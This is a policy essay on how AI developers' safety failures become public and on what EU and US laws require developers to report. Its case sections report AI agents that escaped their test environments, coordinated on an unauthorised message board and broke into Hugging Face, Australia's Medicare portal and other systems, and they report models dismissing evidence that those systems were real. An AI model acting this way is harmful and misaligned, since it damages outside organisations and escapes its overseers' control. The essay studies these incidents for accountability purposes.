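# Publicity in AI enforcement: open proceedings, public disclosure of developers' failures, and their effect on compliance

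## Who can learn of a compliance failure, and at what stage

A compliance failure occurs when an AI developer breaks a safety rule. The rule may be a safety commitment that the developer wrote and published itself, or a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Publicity in AI enforcement concerns what the public learns about such a failure, who discloses it, and when.

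Suppose a developer has publicly promised that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. A manager discovers that the latest model was released nine days before the laboratory finished. The tests came back clean and nobody has complained. The company can tell the authority, its competitors, its customers, everyone, or no one. If it expects a confession to reach the newspapers, it may fix its release process and keep the matter to itself. If it thinks it can safely stay silent, it may not fix the process at all. Much of the disagreement over publicity is about which of these reactions is more common.

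### Three routes to publicity

Arguments about transparency often run together three things: publicity by the regulator, disclosure by the developer, and exposure by others.

The public can learn of a case when a regulator announces an investigation, an accusation or a penalty. In February 2026, for example, the European Commission published its provisional view that TikTok's infinite scroll broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms (Stokel-Walker 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

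Disclosure by the developer is voluntary in some cases and compulsory in others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviewers working within a developer, describes a range from publishing nothing about a review to publishing detailed or continuing reports. Near the middle, a developer might be able to block publication of the findings but would still have to publish the review's purpose and dates. According to the paper, secrecy is likely to make developers more willing to let reviewers in, but also to remove any public pressure to fix what the reviewers find. This prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

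Victims, journalists, researchers and whistleblowers can also expose failures. When users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs, the images circulated publicly, so outsiders could count them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Few failures are this visible. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which someone must detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, and pass the record to somebody who reports it. Shocking chatbot replies that spread on social media are easily reported, but slow or diffuse harm mostly goes unreported, especially when it affects people in remote places or on the margins of society.

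Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined 1,901 recorded AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. That figure doesn't cover disclosures made elsewhere, and a company can admit a failure on its own website but leave it out of a filing written for investors. The incident databases also depend on media coverage, so the count misses failures that nobody exposed. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

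A developer controls only its own disclosure, but it considers the other two routes when deciding whether to disclose. A company has much less to gain from staying silent if it expects an employee to go to the press.

### The stages of an enforcement proceeding

An enforcement proceeding is the series of steps an authority takes to investigate a suspected breach and decide on it. For makers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out most of the steps below. The right-hand column lists what an authority could publish at each step, whether or not it does.

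| Stage | What happens | What the authority could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The authority formally demands documents or answers, usually before it opens a case | That it has sent requests, on what subject, and to whom |
| Opening | The authority starts a case that may end in a fine | The firm's name and the suspected breach |
| Preliminary findings | The authority sends the firm its provisional case, and the firm may ask to see the file | The accusation, in summary or in full |
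| Reply | The firm has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in at most 50 pages | The defence, without business secrets |
| Decision | The authority finds a breach and may impose a fine | The finding, the reasons and the amount |
| Closure | The authority finds no grounds for a fine and ends the case, which it can reopen if, for example, the firm misled it | That the case is over, and why |

The regulation has no article on publishing any of these steps, but it has detailed rules on secrecy. Only the accused firm may see the file, and only once it has received the preliminary findings. Unredacted documents go to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the firm must give in advance. The Commission can override a claim of confidentiality if it sees a stronger interest in disclosure, but must first allow a week for objections. It can also ask firms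 to mark the business secrets in a decision, which suggests that others will eventually read it.

If a risk is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case. These can include keeping a model off the market, which would be hard to do discreetly because customers waiting for the model would presumably notice.

The public can learn the firms' names, the suspected failure and the authority's likely next step before formal proceedings open, as happened with the European Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information to model makers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not identify the companies that received the questions on safety and security. By October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen,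 had publicly confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation, as the Italian news site Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The inquiry concerned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

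Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has gone further and publicised cases stage by stage. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and later announced its preliminary findings on scam advertisements in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. At that point, Meta could examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission had yet to decide whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times explained in *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The public therefore learns of the accusation before the firm has prepared its formal defence. TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings against it "categorically false and entirely meritless" on the day they appeared, according to Stokel-Walker. It is unclear whether the Commission will handle AI Act cases in the same way.

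### What each audience can do with the information

If only the regulator knows of a failure, it can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. It can also compare reports from several firms and notice a pattern no single firm could see. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim cite a study of US data breaches in which a duty to report to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. They suggest deterrence as a possible reason. They also warn that a regulator may prefer not to solicit reports that make it look bad. Outsiders are unlikely to notice this if every report stays confidential.

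Other developers who learn of a failure can check their own systems for the same flaw. Since March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have had a voluntary agreement to exchange some safety information. But they are also competitors, and may use news of a failure for purposes unrelated to safety.

Those affected by a failure can protect themselves, complain, claim compensation or switch to another company, but only if someone tells them they were affected. Some failures have no identifiable victim. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings had covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Their preferred explanation is that such harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

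Once a failure is public, investors, legislators, journalists and independent researchers can learn of it. Attackers can learn of it too, and can exploit a security flaw that the developer has described but not yet repaired. Public knowledge alone does not compel anyone to act. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and the driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' own filings.

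### Compliance failures, safety incidents and near misses

The late laboratory test was a compliance failure but not a safety incident. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Suppose a developer tests a hospital's scheduling agent exactly as law and company policy require, but the agent deletes a week of appointments through a fault that no test had anticipated. Patients miss treatment, so this is an incident but not a compliance failure. Now suppose a developer has promised to monitor every agent that can make payments but switches the monitoring off to save money, and an agent then sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. This is both an incident and a compliance failure.

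Some incidents are hard to classify. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly safety incidents, but whether they also breached the AI Act is disputed. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Some lawyers say the Act covers only models already on the market, but a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

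How a law defines a reportable incident can determine whether anyone reports it at all. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumers' complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

If the customer's bank had stopped the payment to the fraudster, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. It would still be worth studying, because the monitor would still have been missing and the agent would still have misbehaved. Near misses are also far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. No one has established the ratio for AI, and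 Wei and Heim extend the comparison to AI only on the assumption that it behaves like healthcare or other industries. Whatever the ratio, a near miss has no victim to complain and usually leaves nothing for a journalist to find, so the developer is often the only possible source.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by law. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering while the event is still unfolding. The Forum places most near misses under voluntary information sharing, and warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can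 trigger a duty to report.

The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so its caution about broad mandates is unsurprising. But Wei and Heim reach a related conclusion from their study of nine safety-critical industries. They find that systems meant both to help people learn from failures and to hold firms responsible for them are rare, because the two aims often call for opposite designs.

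None of the Forum's channels is meant for the general public, so publicizing a failure is a separate decision in each case. The late laboratory test doesn't fit well into any of these channels. The members' agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but not missed deadlines. There is no damage to contain, and no authority will hear of the lapse unless a law requires it to be reported.

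### Three positions on publicity

Supporters of publicity argue that developers take more care when they expect customers, investors and the press to learn of their failures. They want authorities to name the firm and describe the failure, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether the firm or the authority did its job.

Supporters of confidentiality answer that developers know of many failures that an authority would not find on its own, and will report them only if doing so does not bring publicity. They would let the authority keep reports and names confidential and use what it learns to prevent further failures.

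A mixed approach keeps the reports confidential but publishes the outcomes, in decisions and in anonymized summaries of many reports. It usually also includes lighter penalties for firms that report promptly and heavier ones for firms that knew of a failure and kept quiet.

These positions differ on questions of fact. One is whether exposure loses a developer many customers, investors or staff. If it does not, publicity deters little, but fear of publicity is also a poor excuse for silence. Another is how many failures outsiders would discover without the developer's help. They could count Grok's images but could not have discovered a late laboratory test. A third is how much extra care publicity induces and how many reports it deters in the opening example, since both effects can occur at once. The mixed position also requires firms to believe a promise of confidentiality from an authority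 that publishes outcomes. The leak about the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic gives them some reason to doubt such a promise.

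## How AI developers' safety failures became public

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, traces the news of these cases to the developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required developers to report some incidents, but the public didn't hear of these cases through an official reporting system.

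The table sets out who learned what, and when. In most rows, the date on which the developer knew is the developer's own account.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victims | When the public learned | Who spoke first, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July, though one team had seen warning signs in late May | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, which had caught the intrusion itself |
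| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records |
| An Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, which found the case while gathering records for outside reviewers |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before it told the public | – | When a newspaper asked Google for comment | Google, in reply to *The Wall Street Journal* |
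| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September | The Australian prime minister, after OpenAI had emailed the government |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company did not know whose model had powered the attack, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

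*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI learned that its own model had attacked Hugging Face, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. While investigating a break-in on its own network, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, and from this reply OpenAI discovered that the attacker was its own model. OpenAI told the public the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

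Counting from 20 July, OpenAI was about as quick as it could have been, but it is difficult to say when the company first knew that something was wrong. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that an internal team had seen an agent posting on an unauthorised message board in late May, and had also seen agents reach the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. It took an alert on 19 July to start the investigation that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. Any rule that punishes a firm for keeping quiet about a known failure would have to specify whether a firm knows of the failure when a team sees the signs, as in May, or when managers understand the problem, as in July.

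The details became public in stages. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and called its findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, plus a few accounts during other tests. By 29 July Hugging Face had published its own technical account. Fortune (2026) treated it as evidence that the models had no malicious intent, which OpenAI had until then only asserted. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

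Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, the most embarrassing part of the story, which OpenAI had disclosed in its own report. Hugging Face could see the attack on its servers but could not have known what an OpenAI team had noticed in May. Hugging Face's announcement made the incident public, but the public still needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn about the failure behind it. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published as much if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because Hugging Face had already gone to the public and to law enforcement by the time OpenAI understood what had happened.

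### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's case comes closer to showing what a developer does when nobody is accusing it. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had done something similar. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations involved on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

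Anthropic could probably have told these organisations privately without disclosing the incidents to the public. It went public six days after finding them, which is some evidence against the view that developers disclose only what others are about to expose. That evidence is weakened by the fact that every large developer was under suspicion that week, and discovery by someone else would have looked much worse than disclosure by Anthropic. Going public also had advantages for Anthropic, which used the post to list how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found them through its own review and that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake.

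Anthropic also probably would not have begun its review without OpenAI's disclosure, since the review was a direct response to it. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, made this point in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. In this case, publicity about one developer's failure helped uncover another's. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator could have had the same effect only if the regulator had passed the warning on.

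In August, while assembling records for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a break-in from January in a set of test runs that its first search had missed. It disclosed this on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then, Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

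Anthropic also retracted part of its July account. It had described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it thought had believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that its July claims had been too strong, partly because it had wanted to publish quickly. The July account was also more flattering, although nothing suggests that Anthropic knew better at the time.

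### Cases that outsiders raised

Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. This is the clearest example in the table of disclosure under outside pressure.

An outside tester can also publish what it finds. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged the report later that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An outside laboratory was also running the test in Google's case, but the public heard nothing. Outside testing evidently doesn't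 ensure disclosure unless the testers are free to publish, and a government institute presumably has more freedom to do so than a laboratory that depends on developers for its work.

By mid-September, independent researchers had identified further incidents that they alleged were linked to OpenAI's agents, CNA reported.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI searched for further incidents and found a break-in that nobody in Australia had noticed. On 18 June, one of its agents had got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, when it emailed a publicly listed address. OpenAI said that the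 agent had reached no personal health records.

About two weeks later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach to the public and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, describes delays in Canberra that also contributed to the wait.

OpenAI apologised to Australians in a blog post at the end of September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would also send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing. After the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, Kwon appeared in Sydney on 6 October and opened with another apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand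 more of the facts before it spoke to anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his further explanation that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical counterparts, not ministers.

Anthropic's hasty July explanation shows that wanting to get the facts straight was an understandable reason for waiting. But a firm can report a break-in without explaining why its model did it, and the victim needs only that report to start checking its systems. Kwon came to much the same conclusion, telling the hearing that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

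He also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Both sides of the argument over publicity can use this admission. OpenAI's email led to a rebuke from the prime minister and a hearing at which the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", so another developer might conclude that sending it was a mistake. But much of the anger was about the delay and the choice of a general inbox, so a developer could just as well conclude that it should report sooner and to the right people.

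### How far an outside review could check OpenAI's account

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent its chief scientist. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own report.

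The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the first sets of data were too limited and OpenAI invited them back twice. Each return visit led them to revise their findings considerably. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of one of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

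OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the reviewers, including one it had added. The questions covered which models had taken part, what the agents did and why. The reviewers did not examine OpenAI's investigation, its safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers stated at the top of the report that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

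These limits matter for the table above because the review did not cover the warning signs of late May, which fell outside the agreed period, or OpenAI's handling of them, which was not among the agreed questions. The review therefore gives independent evidence about the agents, but the public still depends on OpenAI to learn when its staff understood the problem and how quickly they reported it.

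The reviewers acknowledged other weaknesses. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. They also had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. These were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on a smaller scale. Wijk and colleagues caught a number of errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

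METR wants much deeper access for a thorough investigation. The Decoder reported that it wants outsiders to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also sees a place for narrower first inquiries that give the public the basic facts sooner, and the six days at OpenAI were closer to that kind of inquiry.

Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR that goes further in some respects. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing records for METR, before the investigation had reported. It had missed the break-in in an earlier search, which it conducted in public view and had every reason to do carefully. Having to give the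 records to METR was apparently a stronger check than Anthropic's own decision to search them.

### Late and incomplete safety reports

A developer can also fail by publishing a safety report late, leaving something out of it, or never publishing it. Outsiders can notice such a failure only if they know what the developer promised to publish and by what date, so the promise has to be public.

Anthropic promised on 30 July to release, within a week, a lightly redacted transcript of one of the three incidents. On 2 September Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. The assessment of 9 September announced that Anthropic was releasing that transcript. If that was its first release, it came about five weeks late, which would be a small failure but one that anyone could have noticed by checking the date.

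Casar had also asked how often in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether the company had told any authority, victim or member of the public. He said the reply of 24 August did not address this and did not fully answer whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. A week after his letter, the company disclosed a fourth incident.

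California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, which judged the notification insufficient, but that it is unclear whether OpenAI was required to report the incident.

### What remains out of sight

By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, Information Age reported. Only a few of these organisations have been publicly named. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, and some victims may prefer to stay anonymous, but a developer can notify many victims while the public learns little. A developer's own understanding of how many incidents occurred can also change. In late July OpenAI had written of "a small number of cases" beyond Hugging Face. It has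 since been spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search some 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, in a review that reaches back to November 2025.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. All of them are break-ins, which leave traces on somebody else's computers that an outsider might notice. An agent that misbehaves entirely within its developer's network leaves no such traces. The known cases therefore can't show how common safety failures are or how often developers admit them. Disclosure counts can't be used to rank the companies either, because a developer that has reported four incidents may have worse models than one that has reported none, or it may have searched harder.

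Disclosure was uneven. One company told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection but took weeks to tell Australia. Outside pressure played a part in several cases, most visibly in Google's. But no developer went unobserved for long in the summer of 2026, and we cannot know what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without Hugging Face's announcement.

### What the companies changed afterwards

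OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop a training run. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, including live monitoring and explicit instructions about which systems are off limits. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when.

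A company that discovers its agents breaking into other people's systems has reasons to act even if nobody else knows, so publicity can't be assumed to have caused all of this. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Anthropic had begun some of its work months before any of this became public. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences.

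The change in how OpenAI notifies victims is more plausibly an effect of exposure, because Australian politicians had complained about its handling of notification. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now inform victims at once, even before it fully understood what had happened, and that it would support compulsory reporting. The week before, OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That was a marked improvement on the Medicare case, but KBC also reports another reason for it. OpenAI had begun to monitor its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, so it found out sooner.

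## What AI laws make public and what they keep confidential

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October 2026 that it would support compulsory reporting. The European Union and California already had reporting laws when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mostly require developers to report incidents to an authority, and they give the public much less information.

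| Law | What firms must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for firms that signed the Code of Practice | Only what the Commission or the firm chooses to disclose |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
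| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined essentially as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | In New York, yearly reports from a new oversight office |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that are material to a listed company's investors | Investors | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | The filing itself |
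| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | The people affected and sometimes regulators | Varies by state | A notice to the people affected |

### Incident reports in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk, in practice the most powerful ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

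The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, where the Act only forbids "undue delay". Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. They must then update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed by July 2026 but Meta had not, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta therefore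 has only the Act's vaguer wording as guidance.

The first report covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the company's response. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, and related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. Such a report would contain answers to many of the questions outsiders had about the Hugging Face break-in. But Article 55 only requires the developer to send it to the authorities and doesn't require the developer to publish it.

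The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, the Commission could presumably use the facts in a report to decide what to investigate.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels for alerting the AI Office. Employees, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain about that firm. Anyone else can use a general complaints tool, but they must identify themselves, and the tool excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model makers. Therefore, if an escaped agent attacks a company's servers and the developer fails to report the attack, the company has no dedicated channel for complaining about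 that failure unless it also builds on the developer's model.

Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether the system is working. On 30 July, Soares quoted a European association of small technology companies complaining that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The next day, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of tracing the attack to its own model.

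### Confidentiality in EU enforcement

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the article also lets the Commission and member states share this information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the Commission could pass a report it received to the US government without making it public.

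More detailed rules in the European Commission's implementing regulation apply once the Commission opens proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Article 8 of the regulation gives the firm the right to see the file. The firm gets every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Outside advisers who see the unredacted file may not tell the firm what the hidden parts contain. If they think the firm needs a particular document for its defence, they have a week to ask the Commission for a version they can pass on. An adviser who joins the firm, or another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it must inform the Commission.

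Access to documents under Article 8 is meant to let the firm answer the accusation, not to inform the public. Anyone who obtains the documents may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act.

Article 9 protects whoever supplied the information. The Commission must not disclose business secrets or other confidential information contained in documents from an open case. It can ask the supplier to justify each claim of confidentiality, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the supplier doesn't reply. If the supplier objects to a planned disclosure, the Commission can overrule the objection in a decision that gives reasons, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

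Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents is taken to agree that it may give access to them under Article 8. If a victim sends in its server logs, or a developer reports a rival's failure, the accused firm's advisers will probably read what was sent.

The Commission can also keep information from the developer. When it evaluates a model, it can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators are doing.

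The regulation's time limits matter to a developer considering whether to conceal a failure. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, even if nobody discovers the conduct until later. A request for information or the opening of proceedings restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. So if a developer conceals a single failure for five years and the Commission takes no such step, the Commission can no longer fine the developer for that failure. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct ends. The Commission could perhaps argue that failing to report a serious incident is a continuing breach, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

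### Whether the Commission must publish its decisions

Articles 8 and 9 protect the contents of documents but do not make the existence of a case confidential. The Commission could announce that it has opened proceedings, name the firm and describe the suspected breach without revealing a business secret. The regulation neither requires nor forbids such an announcement.

The AI Act's article on fines does not require the European Commission to inform the public of the fines it imposes. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for breaking the Act's rules, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to take corrective measures. It must inform the AI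 Board, which represents the member states, of fines "as appropriate".

A platform that breaks the Digital Services Act can expect to be named in a published decision, which is not certain for a developer fined under the AI Act. Article 80 of the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish its decisions on breaches, fines, interim measures and binding commitments. The Commission must name the parties and give the main content of the decision, including any penalty, while protecting confidential information.

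The difference is smaller in the early stages of a case. Article 80 requires the Commission to publish its decisions, but not the opening of proceedings or preliminary findings, so that article did not oblige it to announce its provisional case against Meta. It could also announce provisional cases against AI developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists public disclosure of enforcement actions among the measures that may follow a failure to report under the AI Act. The Commission's draft regulation would have allowed it to give a publicly accused firm as little as 14 days to reply, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but the minimum is now a week longer.

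The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the changes gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and extended its authority to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The changes did not amend Article 101 to require that fines be published.

### State laws in the US

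California's SB 53, which has applied since the beginning of 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Arnold and Llerena describe existing state laws as requiring little more in the report than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 also requires the developer to say why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official who read only such a report would not learn how hard it was for the model to escape, how long the developer took to notice, or whether there were earlier warnings. The EU's Code calls for much more detail, but those answers aren't automatically public either.

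SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them by filing a request. State officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

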